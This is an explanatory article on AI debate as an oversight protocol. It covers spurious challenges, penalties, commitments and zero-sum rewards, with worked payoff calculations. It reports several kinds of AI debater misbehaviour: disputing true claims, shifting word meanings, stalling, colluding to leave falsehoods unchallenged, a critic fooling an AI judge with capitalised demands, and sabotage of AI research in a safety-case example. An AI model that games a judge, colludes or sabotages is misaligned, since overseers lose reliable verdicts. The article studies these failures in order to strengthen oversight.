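# Making false disagreement costly in AI debate: commitments, consistency checks and penalties

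## How an AI debate works and where false disagreement enters

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, picks a winner. The verdict then serves as a training reward or as a check on an answer before anyone acts on it. The debate protocol is the set of rules for who may say what, in which order, and how the verdict becomes a reward.

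In an AI debate, a judge who cannot follow a long argument relies on the opposing debater to point out the step that fails. This accusation is called a challenge. But a debater can also make a spurious challenge, disputing a step it has no good reason to think false because the dispute might win it the debate. If spurious challenges help debaters win, debaters will learn to make them in training, and the verdicts will be poor evidence of which answer is true.

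### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic game. Both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge then names the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss and neither benefits from going easy on the other. After training, the system can give its answer without a debate.

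"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line through the tree of all possible arguments. If both debaters are strong, each will steer towards the weakest part of the other's case, so a single line is evidence about the whole tree. For debates to stay this short, a debater has to lose for making one flawed argument, however many good ones they also made. Alice would also lose if she dropped Alaska halfway through and proposed Hawaii.

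Irving and colleagues base the proposal on one claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say only experiments can show whether it is true in a given setting.

To see how far the game could reach in principle, they replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, that is, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, this judge can answer the problems in the class P. If one debater may hand it a solution to check, it reaches NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check but perhaps hard to find. A reply from the other debater takes it a step further. When the number of turns may itself grow polynomially, the judge reaches PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory and as much time as it liked. Perfect play in a turn-limited game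 of Go is one of these. The proof is short, because every PSPACE problem already has the shape of a debate: a question *q* has the answer yes exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

or in words, when Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until the judge H checks the finished transcript and accepts.

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, and a judge who applies its procedure without error. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. Under these assumptions a spurious challenge is harmless, because whoever disputes a true claim must keep disputing until the debate reaches a step the judge can check, and loses there.

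"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The judge identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when an honest debater and a liar chose the pixels, each arguing for a digit named in advance. The debaters could pick misleading pixels but could not lie about a pixel's value, so neither could falsely dispute the evidence the other showed.

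### Completeness and soundness

Theorists want a debate protocol to be complete and sound. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) defines both properties for a debate in which Alice defends a claim by breaking it into subclaims and Bob looks for a bad one. Completeness means that if the claim is correct, Alice can win by breaking it down honestly and correctly, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that if the claim is incorrect, Bob can win with overwhelming probability by honestly following the protocol, whatever Alice does.

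The probabilities can be closer together. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras prove a version in which the judge accepts a true answer with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5, if the debater on the correct side plays honestly. Taking a majority vote over enough repeated debates can bring these probabilities as close to 1 and 0 as desired.

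Debate protocols can be compared by what soundness requires of Bob. The soundness guarantee in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) is that for every strategy Alice might use, Bob has some strategy that gains him the advantage. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* points out that Bob's strategy may then depend on Alice's, potentially in a complicated way. Bob's job is much easier to learn if he can win simply by following the rules.

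Spurious challenges mainly threaten completeness, since an honest Alice with the right answer may lose to them. The remedies tend to threaten soundness, because a rule that deters Bob from making false challenges can also deter him from making true ones.

### Counting the primes up to 20

*Writeup*, a 2020 account of experiments at OpenAI by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a game played in rounds. In each round, both debaters support their position with a few subclaims, and each may challenge any part of the other's argument. The challenged debater can concede, which removes the point from dispute, or contest the challenge. One contested challenge becomes the subject of the next round. When no contested challenge remains, or the debate reaches its depth limit, the judge rules on the last round, and that ruling decides the whole debate.

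Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 20. The honest debater correctly says 8 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), and the dishonest debater says 9. To get to 9, the dishonest debater must count an extra prime somewhere, and it claims that there are five up to 10. The honest debater says four, and the next round covers only the numbers up to 10. The dishonest debater then claims that there are two primes from 6 to 10, and the honest debater says there is one. The judge can settle this by checking those five numbers, without counting all the primes up to 20. Debate reduces the judge's work even more on larger problems. By halving the range each time, debaters could narrow a dispute over a million numbers to a single number in about twenty rounds.

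The dishonest debater could have exploited the ambiguity of "between". There are three primes up to 5, so a total of five needs two more. If "between 5 and 10" includes 5, then 5 and 7 both qualify and the subclaim is true, but the total counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the addition is correct but the subclaim is false. A debater that can choose the meaning after hearing the challenge can defend whichever part is under attack. Here the honest debater had already settled the meaning through cross-examination, by asking a separate copy of its opponent.

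### Five kinds of false disagreement

Real debates have fallible judges, vague words, limited length and debaters of limited ability, and their rewards may not be perfectly opposed. Each of these gives false disagreement a way in. The primes debate can supply an example of every kind:

1. Disputing a true claim: the honest debater says that there are four primes between 10 and 20, and the opponent insists on three because the judge might overlook one.
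2. Shifting the meaning of a word when pressed: "between 5 and 10" includes the 5 when the count is under attack and excludes it when the addition is.
3. Disputing a true but irrelevant detail: the honest debater mentions that Euclid proved there is no largest prime, and the opponent spends the round denying that it was Euclid.
4. Disputing in order to delay or force a draw: the opponent keeps asking what "prime" means until the rounds run out.
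5. Disagreement staged by debaters who share a goal: both argue heatedly about the numbers above 10 and leave a false count below 10 alone.

The plainest case of false disagreement is disputing a true claim, and a debater that expects to lose has little reason not to do so. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton's team at Google DeepMind trained one model to solve competition mathematics problems and another to criticise the solutions in front of an AI judge. The critic pointed to specific mistakes, but it also wrote in bold and capitals and demanded that the judge reject the solution for what it called a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of its criticism, the critic fooled the judge and accuracy collapsed during training. The team tolerates a lying critic in principle, because it keeps only the solver's first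 answer and discards the rest of the debate. It still had to cap the length of the criticism, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton concede that the cap may also shut out substantive criticism, a tradeoff between completeness and soundness.

Shifting meanings caused problems in the human debates that Barnes and colleagues ran on physics puzzles. One puzzle concerned an iceberg with an air bubble inside it, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't cause a spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would cause a spill, but its displacement doesn't increase. The honest debater could in principle explain this to the judge, but the explanation did not work reliably in a few hundred characters.

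Debaters can gain from disputing side issues partly because one flawed argument loses the debate. Irving and colleagues saw that this rule is a problem for arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence, since an opponent could always attack the weakest piece. They suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. Telling the judge to ignore irrelevant points would not easily solve the problem. A commenter on the 2020 write-up expected a debater caught in a real error to immediately argue that the error was irrelevant.

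The dishonest debater was already stalling in the same physics experiments, before the debates had explicit rounds. When asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, it pretended not to understand and asked a question of its own. Barnes and colleagues also feared a more serious version, in which the dishonest side forces a draw with an argument so long that neither debater can find its flaw. Irving and colleagues compare a losing debater to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight, since a debater who is losing has reason to gamble on confusion if only winning counts. They suggest replacing the win-or-lose result with a graded score, which would penalise gambles that worsen the expected result but would need more information from the judge.

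Debaters have a reason to stage disagreement when their rewards are not fully opposed, and well-meant rule changes can create such rewards. Irving and colleagues warn that rewarding both debaters whenever both seem honest encourages them to agree on a consistent pair of lies. *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, a 2020 forum post, examines the opposite change, penalizing both debaters when a debate is inconclusive. Suppose a debater sees a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the other's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points but carry a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater would mention the flaw if confusing the judge led to a draw, but does better to stay quiet if it makes both debaters lose. Even fully opposed rewards discourage collusion only between debaters that are trying to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that already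 misaligned models could collude to fool the judge, and they rely on starting debate training before models become misaligned.

### Why the judge cannot punish every loser

Punishing whoever loses a dispute would sometimes punish honest debaters. Losing shows at most that a debater was wrong, and honest debaters are sometimes wrong. They can also be unclear. Barnes and colleagues gave debaters 250 characters for a claim and its supporting argument, and concluded that the judge could not make every ambiguous speaker lose, because the honest debater would inevitably be ambiguous too. An honest debater may also know that an argument fails without being able to say where. And since the judge makes mistakes, some punishments would fall on debaters who were right.

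Heavy penalties can even cause false disagreement. Under the 2018 rules, a debater that changes its position loses, so one that makes an honest mistake does better to defend it than to withdraw it. Irving and colleagues considered giving each turn to a new pair of debaters, which would have no reason to defend an earlier debater's mistake. The judge would then have to score every statement separately, which may be much harder than deciding who won overall.

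Barnes and colleagues told their judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so that compelling evidence of a lie settled the debate. They worried that if only complete honesty wins reliably, a model that becomes honest most of the time during training would get no credit for the improvement and might never learn to be completely honest.

### What a developer would have to defend

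The question now matters in practice because AI models increasingly judge other models' work. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to train the next generation of models on rewards supplied by current ones. When their team trained a solver against an AI judge with no opponent, the judge's rewards kept rising while the solver's true accuracy peaked early and then fell. With a debate opponent, accuracy reached a higher peak and levelled off there. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the known correct answers.

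*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would need to show before relying on such training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. The paper's case concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre and sends back a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre.

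The developer would have to defend four claims. The first is that training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game. The second is that an agent that plays this well makes mistakes in no more than a small fraction of cases. The third is that continued training during use keeps the error rate low. The fourth is that an agent with that error rate cannot do unacceptable harm, because effective sabotage would take more bad actions than it can get past the debates. False disagreement threatens the second claim, which links good play to correct answers. If any of the five kinds wins debates, an agent can play very well and still be wrong, and training it longer will not help.

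In an example of such a break from Buhl and colleagues, a debater could define the same term differently in two subclaims, making an invalid argument look valid. A judge who sees only the small claims at the bottom might never notice. They write that cross-examination guards against this, but that prover-estimator debate, the protocol their sketch relies on, does not.

The sketch also makes three assumptions. People's judgements on small claims must be good enough. The protocol must not let a debater win with an argument whose flaw nobody can find. And the developer needs evidence that the models are not avoiding successful moves during training so that those moves are not reinforced. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to obtain this evidence. They also left blank the evidence for stability, which means that small errors in the subclaims rarely change the conclusion. Prover-estimator debate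 needs stability to give useful answers.

Later tests have not filled these gaps. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models under the prover-estimator rules, and the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had more encouraging results in *When does debate help a weak judge?* With recent models, debate improved on advice from a single AI, but only when the weak judge was above a certain level of ability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment safety cases justify a system after its developers have built it, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Buhl and colleagues did not claim that their case was finished, and they judged that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

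## Calculating when a false challenge pays

For a given set of rules, we can calculate whether a false challenge benefits a debater from what the debater stands to gain and lose by making it. The rules that Barnes and colleagues used at OpenAI are a good place to start, because they allow a single dispute to decide the whole debate.

### Conceding or contesting a challenge

Under these rules, a debater may raise any number of challenges in a round. If the challenged debater concedes one, the objection becomes part of that debater's argument. If it contests one, the next round may be only about that point, so it risks losing the whole debate if it is wrong there.

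The rules do not specify which contested challenge goes forward. Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose, to test the rules under bad conditions. A dishonest debater can therefore make several weak challenges and pursue whichever contested one looks most promising.

Barnes and colleagues noticed that a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from any challenge that has a better than 10% chance of success. In the debate about primes, the debater that claims there are nine up to 20 expects to lose. It would gain by denying that there are four primes between 10 and 20 if the judge would overlook one of them 15% of the time. The honest debater also decides by comparing its chances, not directly by whether the claim is true. It gains from contesting a challenge only if it is more likely to win on that point than to win the debate after conceding it.

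### The threshold for a challenge

Barnes and colleagues did not include an extra penalty for a failed challenge. Adding one gives a more general condition, which was derived for this reference and is not a published result.

Let *w* be a debater's chance of winning without the challenge, *q* the chance that the judge upholds the challenge, and *P* the penalty for a failed challenge, measured in units of one win. A debater that stays silent can expect *w*. A debater that challenges wins the debate with probability *q*. Otherwise it loses the debate and also pays *P*. Challenging pays when

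q − P(1 − q) > w, or equivalently q > (w + P)/(1 + P).

With no penalty, the condition is simply that *q* exceeds *w*, as in the 10% example. The thresholds for other values are:

| Chance of winning without the challenge | P = 0 | P = 0.5 | P = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| w = 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| w = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| w = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

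For the losing debater with *w* = 0.1, a penalty of half a win raises the threshold from 0.10 to 0.40, so denying that there are four primes between 10 and 20, which has a 15% chance of success, is no longer worthwhile.

The threshold also rises with *w*, so a debater that is ahead needs a much higher chance that the judge will agree with its challenge than one that is behind. A debater with a 90% chance of winning gains nothing by pointing out a false claim unless the judge is more than 90% likely to agree. Honest debaters with good cases will often be ahead, so the rule that the last dispute decides the debate discourages some true challenges even when there is no penalty.

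The formula treats a challenge as one dispute that settles the debate. If several rounds follow, *q* is the chance of winning at the end of them. The threshold matters even if debaters never calculate it, because training will tend to reinforce challenges that earn more reward than staying silent.

### Why the judge limits what a penalty can do

Suppose an honest debater with a 0.3 chance of winning as things stand spots a false claim, and the judge would uphold a challenge to it with probability 0.6. At *P* = 0.5 the threshold is 0.53, so the debater challenges the claim. At *P* = 1 the threshold is 0.65, so the debater stays silent about an error that the judge would probably have recognised.

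Rearranging the condition gives the largest penalty a debater will risk, which is (*q* − *w*)/(1 − *q*). For this honest debater it is 0.75. For a dishonest debater with *w* = 0.1 and a false challenge that would fool the judge 40% of the time, it is 0.5. Any penalty between 0.5 and 0.75 stops the false challenge but leaves the true one worth making.

But if the false challenge would fool the judge half the time, only a penalty of at least 0.8 deters it. A penalty that high also deters the honest debater's true challenge, so no penalty works for this pair of debaters. If both debaters have the same chance of winning without a challenge, some penalty will work as long as the judge upholds the true challenge more often than the false one. If the dishonest debater's chance is lower, the judge has to be better at telling the two challenges apart, because a debater that expects to lose anyway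 gives up little by making a false challenge.

In the 2020 write-up, Barnes and colleagues suggested a version of cross-examination for human teams that would give a spurious accusation good odds. A debater can accuse an opponent of changing its meaning to suit the later argument. The opponent's partner, who has not seen the later argument, answers the same question. The accuser's partner sees both answers and tries to pick the one from the person who had not seen the argument. A correct guess wins the debate. A commenter pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so a team with less than a 50% chance of winning should make the accusation whether or not it believes it, even if a wrong guess loses the debate. By the formula, deterring that team takes an extra penalty of 1 − 2*w*, or 0.8 of a win when *w* is 0.1. The thread also includes a request for a rule under which a spurious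 accusation has almost no chance of success. That would be the better fix, because lowering those odds does not hurt an honest accuser.

The judge may also get worse at separating true from false challenges as training succeeds. The forum post *How should AI debate be judged?* (abramdemski, 2020) considers debates in which one debater answers first and the other must give a different answer. A well-trained first debater takes the best answer, so the second is usually wrong. A judge who knows this will tend to dismiss whatever the second debater says against the first. If the first debater then makes a mistake, a true challenge has a low *q*, and a penalty makes the second debater even less likely to raise it. The post suggests, among other remedies, not telling the judge who answered first, though the debaters might find ways to reveal it.

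### Who should receive the penalty

A failed challenger loses *P* whether the developer gives the penalty to the opponent or destroys it, so the challenger's threshold is the same. The difference lies in what the opponent gains. (The calculations in the rest of this section are also this reference's own, unless a source is named.)

Suppose again that the challenger has *w* = 0.3 and the penalty is 0.5. Without a challenge, the opponent wins with probability 0.7. If it faces a challenge that the judge would uphold 40% of the time, its chance of winning falls to 0.6, so it prefers not to be challenged. But if it also collects the penalty when the challenge fails, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, which gives it a reason to provoke the challenge. It could do this by stating a true claim so that it looks false, or by leaving out an easy step that it can supply later.

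A challenger that knows its chances will not take this bait, because 0.4 is below its threshold of 0.53. Baiting works only on a debater that overestimates how likely the judge is to agree with it. An honest debater can easily make this mistake, since it may be misled about the claim, the judge, or both. Destroying the penalty removes most of the incentive to bait, because the opponent then gains only from challenges with less than a 0.3 chance of success, compared with 0.53 when it collects the penalty. However, the two debaters' rewards then no longer add up to a fixed total, which creates a different problem.

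Developers could also deduct points from a debater for pursuing a dispute, whatever its outcome. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* replaced the rules in the 2020 write-up and introduced "recursion payments". At the end of each round, both debaters state whether they would give up a small part of their score to take the argument further. If only one is willing, it loses that part of its score and chooses the next point. If both are willing, one is selected at random, and if neither is, the debate ends. The payments were meant to stop a dishonest debater from raising the same question whenever it had control, which could keep the debate from ever reaching a point the judge could understand.

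If the debate still ends in a simple win or loss, a challenge with a fee *f* is worthwhile when *q* exceeds *w* + *f*. For the losing debater with *w* = 0.1, a fee of 0.3 sets the same threshold as a penalty of 0.5, which is 0.40. For the honest debater with *w* = 0.3, the threshold is 0.60 with the fee and 0.53 with the penalty. The fee deters honest challengers more because they pay it even when they are right. A deposit that is returned after a successful challenge avoids this problem.

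### Penalising a debater that contests a valid challenge

If only challengers can be penalised, a debater caught in a false claim has little reason to admit it. If conceding would leave it no chance of winning, it does better to contest every valid challenge, even when its chance of success is small.

Let *c* be the debater's chance of winning after a concession and *R* the penalty for contesting and losing. By the same reasoning as before, the debater gains from contesting when the judge's chance of siding with it exceeds (c + R)/(1 + R). If a concession would leave the debater no chance of winning (*c* = 0), this threshold rises from 0 without a penalty to 0.33 at *R* = 0.5 and 0.50 at *R* = 1.

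The penalty can also deter honest debaters from defending true claims. Suppose an honest debater's true claim is falsely challenged, and the judge would side with it 60% of the time if it defended the claim, while it would have a 30% chance of winning if it conceded. It defends the claim when the penalty *R* is 0.5 but concedes when *R* is 1, so a heavy penalty for contesting can make a false challenge succeed without any argument.

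Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the OpenAI rules, described a planned change of this kind in a reply to abramdemski. Under the existing rules, once the debaters took up a disagreement about part of the question, the judge ignored the original question and ruled only on that part. Under the planned rules, the debaters would then return to the original question and could make new arguments or concede. A debater that had made a claim about the original question that it couldn't defend would eventually be penalized for it, in addition to whatever it had earned in the dispute over the part.

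Another rule transfers *P* from the loser of a contested challenge to the winner. A successful challenger then gains the win plus *P*, and its threshold becomes (w + P)/(1 + 2P). For the honest debater with *w* = 0.3, the threshold is 0.40 at *P* = 0.5 and 0.43 at *P* = 1. Its chance of success is 0.6, so it challenges in both cases. For a debater that is behind (*w* < 0.5), the threshold stays below one half however large *P* is, whereas increasing a penalty on challengers alone pushes the threshold towards 1.

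This protects honest challengers but weakens deterrence. With *w* = 0.1 and *P* = 1, a false challenge is worth making if it would fool the judge more than 37% of the time, compared with 55% when only the challenger can be penalised. The arrangement also works only if the opponent contests the challenge, because neither side pays if the opponent concedes. Making the loser pay therefore suits questions on which the judge is usually right once the dispute is small enough, and does harm where the judge is usually wrong.

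### What the judge should infer from a concession or a silence

When a debate ends without a contested challenge, the judge has to decide how to treat points that the debaters conceded or never raised. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that they would probably have accepted any conceded challenge if the debaters had argued it out, and that no other claim was open to an obvious challenge they would probably have accepted. The researchers were "pretty sure" that these instructions were wrong.

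Suppose an opponent falsely denies that Euclid proved there is no largest prime. The honest debater has an 80% chance of winning the debate if it lets this pass, but if it contests the point, the judge will side with it only 70% of the time. The honest debater therefore does better to concede. A judge following the instructions would then conclude that the denial was probably valid, although the same judge would have rejected it 70% of the time after hearing the argument.

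A debater's silence about a claim is also weak evidence that the claim is true, and heavier penalties for failed challenges make it weaker. The judge can infer only that the debater saw no challenge whose chance of success exceeded its threshold. For a debater that would otherwise have an even chance of winning, that threshold is 0.5 without a penalty and 0.75 with a penalty equal to the value of one win. With that penalty, the debater may leave unchallenged a claim that the judge would have rejected almost three times in four.

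Barnes and colleagues pointed out that how the judge should interpret silence depends on when debaters stay silent, which in turn depends on how the judge will interpret it. Suppose a debater has a challenge with a 0.5 chance of success, and the penalty is 0.5. If the judge accepts unchallenged claims as true, silence might leave the debater a 0.2 chance of winning. A challenge is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above 0.47, so the debater speaks. If the judge treats unchallenged claims as unproven, silence might leave the debater a 0.4 chance of winning, which raises the threshold to 0.60, so the debater stays silent. A developer therefore has to choose the penalty and the judge's instructions together.

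In his answer to abramdemski, Christiano suggested that what the judge infers from silence should depend on how many rounds remain. With no rounds left, the judge should infer nothing from silence and simply make a best guess. With *N* + 1 rounds available and no challenge, the judge should assume that each debater could have defended each of its statements in a debate of *N* rounds. Christiano acknowledged that this would be untrue early in training. Even at the end of training, the judge would know only that neither debater expected to win such a debate by a significant margin. He called the question of what a judge may conclude from this "basically the open research question". In the meantime, OpenAI told its judges to assume that both debaters' answers were reasonable.

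abramdemski raised two difficulties about timing. If unanswered statements count as established, debaters will compete for the last word. And if debaters know when the debate will end, they can save their indefensible statements for the final turn. abramdemski proposed ending debates at random, so that every statement faces the same expected amount of further scrutiny. Christiano's answer was that a judge with no rounds left should not accept "X because Y and Z" unless Y, Z and the step to X are all self-evident. On this view, a late claim gains little from being unanswerable, as long as judges can resist it.

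A debater may also withhold its own reasons. abramdemski imagined a debate over the sum of a long list of numbers, in which the first debater caught in a falsehood loses. One debater says the sum is 92 and refuses to break it down, because any further claim would only give its opponent something to attack. Christiano replied that if one debater justifies its answer, and the other neither justifies its own nor challenges that justification, the first should win. A judge can thus hold a debater's silence about its own claims against it, while giving a claim only limited credit for going unchallenged.

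### Zero-sum rewards and staged disagreement

The penalties considered so far can deter a debater that disputes too much, but the main protection against staged disagreement is the zero-sum reward that Irving and colleagues proposed.

Suppose the debaters in the primes example agree not to challenge the false count below 10, and each wins half of these debates. Either could expose the false count and win, say, 90% of the time, leaving the other with 10%. The other debater cannot offer enough to prevent this, because under zero-sum rewards it can only give up its own wins, and the two cannot both win more than half on average. Zero-sum rewards do not penalize the staged debate itself, since both debaters earn as much from it as two equals would from an honest one. They protect against it by giving each debater an incentive to break the agreement, but a debater has that incentive only if it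 can find the false count.

Adding a shared reward weakens the protection. If both debaters receive a bonus whenever the judge thinks both were honest, staging a disagreement gives each of them half a win plus the bonus. Exposing the false count still gives 0.9, so in a single debate each debater does better by staying silent if the bonus is more than 0.4. A smaller bonus might be enough if the debaters expect to meet again and return the favor.

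If the penalty is destroyed, the debaters' combined reward is 1 when no challenge fails and 1 − *P* when one does, so they do best together when neither makes a risky challenge. In a single debate, each still gains from any challenge above its threshold. But training one model to maximise both sides' combined score would teach it to leave doubtful claims unchallenged. Giving the penalty to the opponent avoids this but restores the incentive to bait. Baiting seems the lesser danger when debaters can predict the judge well, because they will then decline most of the bait.

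Penalising both debaters for an inconclusive debate has a more selective effect. In the earlier example, a debater could gain 5 percentage points by pointing out a hard-to-explain flaw, at a 10% risk of confusing the judge. Suppose the 5 points apply only if the judge is not confused, and confusion counts as a loss for both debaters. A debater with an even chance of winning then wins with probability 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 if it mentions the flaw, slightly less than the 0.5 it gets from silence. If confusion instead leads to a draw worth half a win, mentioning the flaw is worth 0.495 + 0.05 = 0.545, so the debater mentions it. A debater with only a 40% chance should mention the flaw under either rule, since even under the joint penalty it would win with probability 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405. With these numbers, the joint penalty silences debaters whose chance of winning is already above 45%, and honest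 debaters with good cases will often be among them.

Rewards can be zero-sum without being all or nothing. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes training debaters with rewards based on the judge's confidence. If the judge is 75% confident in one debater's answer, that debater gets a small positive reward and the other a small negative one. Vanessa Kosoy, replying to abramdemski, proposed a similar rule in which the judge gives a separate probability that each answer is correct, and each debater's reward is its own answer's probability minus the other's. With probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the rewards are 0.5 and −0.5.

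Under Kosoy's rule, two debaters that give the same answer both receive zero, whether the answer is true or false. abramdemski objected that the debate would then provide no training signal, and preferred to encourage different answers by awarding ties to whoever answered first. But if the first debater has already given the best answer, the second's best strategy is a plausible lie, so a rule meant to stop debaters from agreeing too easily produces false disagreement. Rohin Shah, in the same thread, suggested discarding debates in which both answers are the same and sampling again, or rewarding variety early in training and phasing this out later.

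Kosoy preferred yes-or-no questions with one debater assigned to each side, so the judge has no reason to expect either one to be the liar. Critics replied that many apparently simple questions have answers such as "it depends", which neither debater would defend. Assigning sides also forces one debater in every such debate to defend a wrong answer. A penalty can teach that debater to stop disputing true claims and accept that it will lose, but not to give the right answer.

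## Making debaters commit to their claims before they are challenged

A penalty for false challenges works only if the judge knows exactly what the challenged debater claimed. If that debater can reword its claim after hearing the challenge, it can make an honest challenger look wrong and incur the penalty. A commitment prevents this by fixing a debater's position before the other side responds.

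In cryptography, a commitment must be binding, so that the person who made it cannot change it later, and hiding, so that nobody can read it early. Dodis (2012), in *Introduction to Cryptography*, compares it to a locked box whose contents are hidden and which opens in only one way. Debates always need commitments to be binding, but they need hiding only when both debaters are supposed to move at once, because without it the slower debater could read the other's move before choosing its own.

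### Written positions

The simplest commitment is an opening answer that the judge keeps on record. The digit experiment by Irving and colleagues shows how much this can be worth. In the version described earlier, the liar named a false digit before either side revealed a pixel. In a second version the liar named nothing in advance and won if the judge settled on any wrong digit. The honest debater won this often:

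| Pixels revealed | First to move | Liar uncommitted | Liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 6 | Honest debater | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |

On average, commitment raised the honest debater's win rate from 59.7% to 85.2% with four pixels and from 74.4% to 88.9% with six. The committed liar could still pick whichever false digit best suited the image, but it could not start by suggesting a 9 and then switch to a 4 when the honest debater's pixels ruled out the 9.

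Commitment also made the order of play matter less. With four pixels, the honest debater gained 17.4 percentage points from moving second when the liar was uncommitted, but only 2.9 points when it was committed. Commitment probably helps less with written positions, since most claims in ordinary language are less precise than a digit.

### Opening arguments written at the same time

If one debater writes its opening argument first, the other can fit its position to what it has read. Developers can avoid this by collecting both arguments before showing either. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), ten language models debated six policy motions this way. In every round, including the opening, neither model saw the other's speech for that round before writing its own.

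Some evidence suggests that speaking order affects who wins. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had four models debate 145 moral and opinion questions before an AI judge. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) therefore uses simultaneous turns and swaps the order in which the judge reads each round's arguments.

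By contrast, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found no significant difference between simultaneous and sequential turns. The two results are compatible because Carro and colleagues measured who won on questions with no agreed answer, whereas Kenton and colleagues measured how often the judge was right, and a bias towards the second speaker partly cancels out if the honest debater speaks second half the time. Neither team trained its debaters, so training might still teach models to exploit speaking second.

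A developer can test whether speaking last gives an advantage by running the same debates in both orders. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) analyses a simplified model of debate in which this advantage can be as large as δ, even between perfect debaters. In that model, the debate's error is at least δ/2. A large change in the results when the order is reversed therefore suggests that the debate itself may be inaccurate, and having the debaters speak simultaneously can remove the order effect without removing the error.

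Irving and colleagues expected simultaneous turns to make the game noisier or harder to learn, because a debater no longer knows which move it is answering.

### No new arguments in rebuttal

Even when both sides open at the same time, a debater can hold back its best argument until nobody can answer it. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 forum post, describes AI critics that learned to save their most valuable criticism for the final turn. The post recommends borrowing a rule from American policy debate, a school and college competition. Each speaker gives a "constructive" speech of eight or nine minutes and later a shorter rebuttal. Rebuttals may only continue arguments from the constructive speeches, and judges ignore anything new.

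Ethan Elasky, a former competitive debater who works on AI debate, suggested a more flexible version in the comments. Each side would set out its full case at the start, then add arguments only in direct response to something new from the other side. A critic could not wait until its last speech to attack a step it could have attacked in its first. Elasky also pointed out that without such a rule, simultaneous turns could lead both sides to save arguments for the end.

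The rule can hurt an honest debater that finds a real flaw late. The judge must then either ignore a valid challenge or accept that something the opponent said counts as new. A dishonest debater will also claim that the opponent said something new, so the judge must be able to tell whether an argument was available earlier. This is easier when the opening case is a list of numbered steps than when it is an essay.

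### Committing to a threshold

Some questions depend on a calculation that nobody can run in full. One forum proposal describes a judge who has a submarine's blueprint and wants to know whether the submarine will be watertight at a depth of one kilometre. The judge trusts a physics simulator, but running it at one-nanometre resolution would take ten thousand years. A coarse simulation would be quick but might give the wrong answer.

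The judge asks each debater for the resolution below which its conclusion always holds. One commits to the claim that every simulation finer than 1 cm will show a watertight submarine, and the other that every simulation finer than 1 mm will show a leak. The judge then runs the simulation at 1 mm, the finer of the two resolutions. The debaters predict opposite results at that resolution, so the run refutes one of them. If even this run would take the judge too long, the debaters can argue about its result under an ordinary debate protocol.

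Debaters do not need to hide this commitment. If the honest debater is right that the submarine is watertight at every resolution below 1 cm, its opponent gains nothing from seeing that figure, because any finer simulation will also show a watertight submarine. But an opponent could name a resolution of one nanometre and make the deciding simulation too large to compute. The proposal does not specify the incentives. A penalty that rises with the amount of computation would discourage such a choice, but it would also fall on an honest debater whose question needs a fine simulation.

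### Short commitments to long arguments

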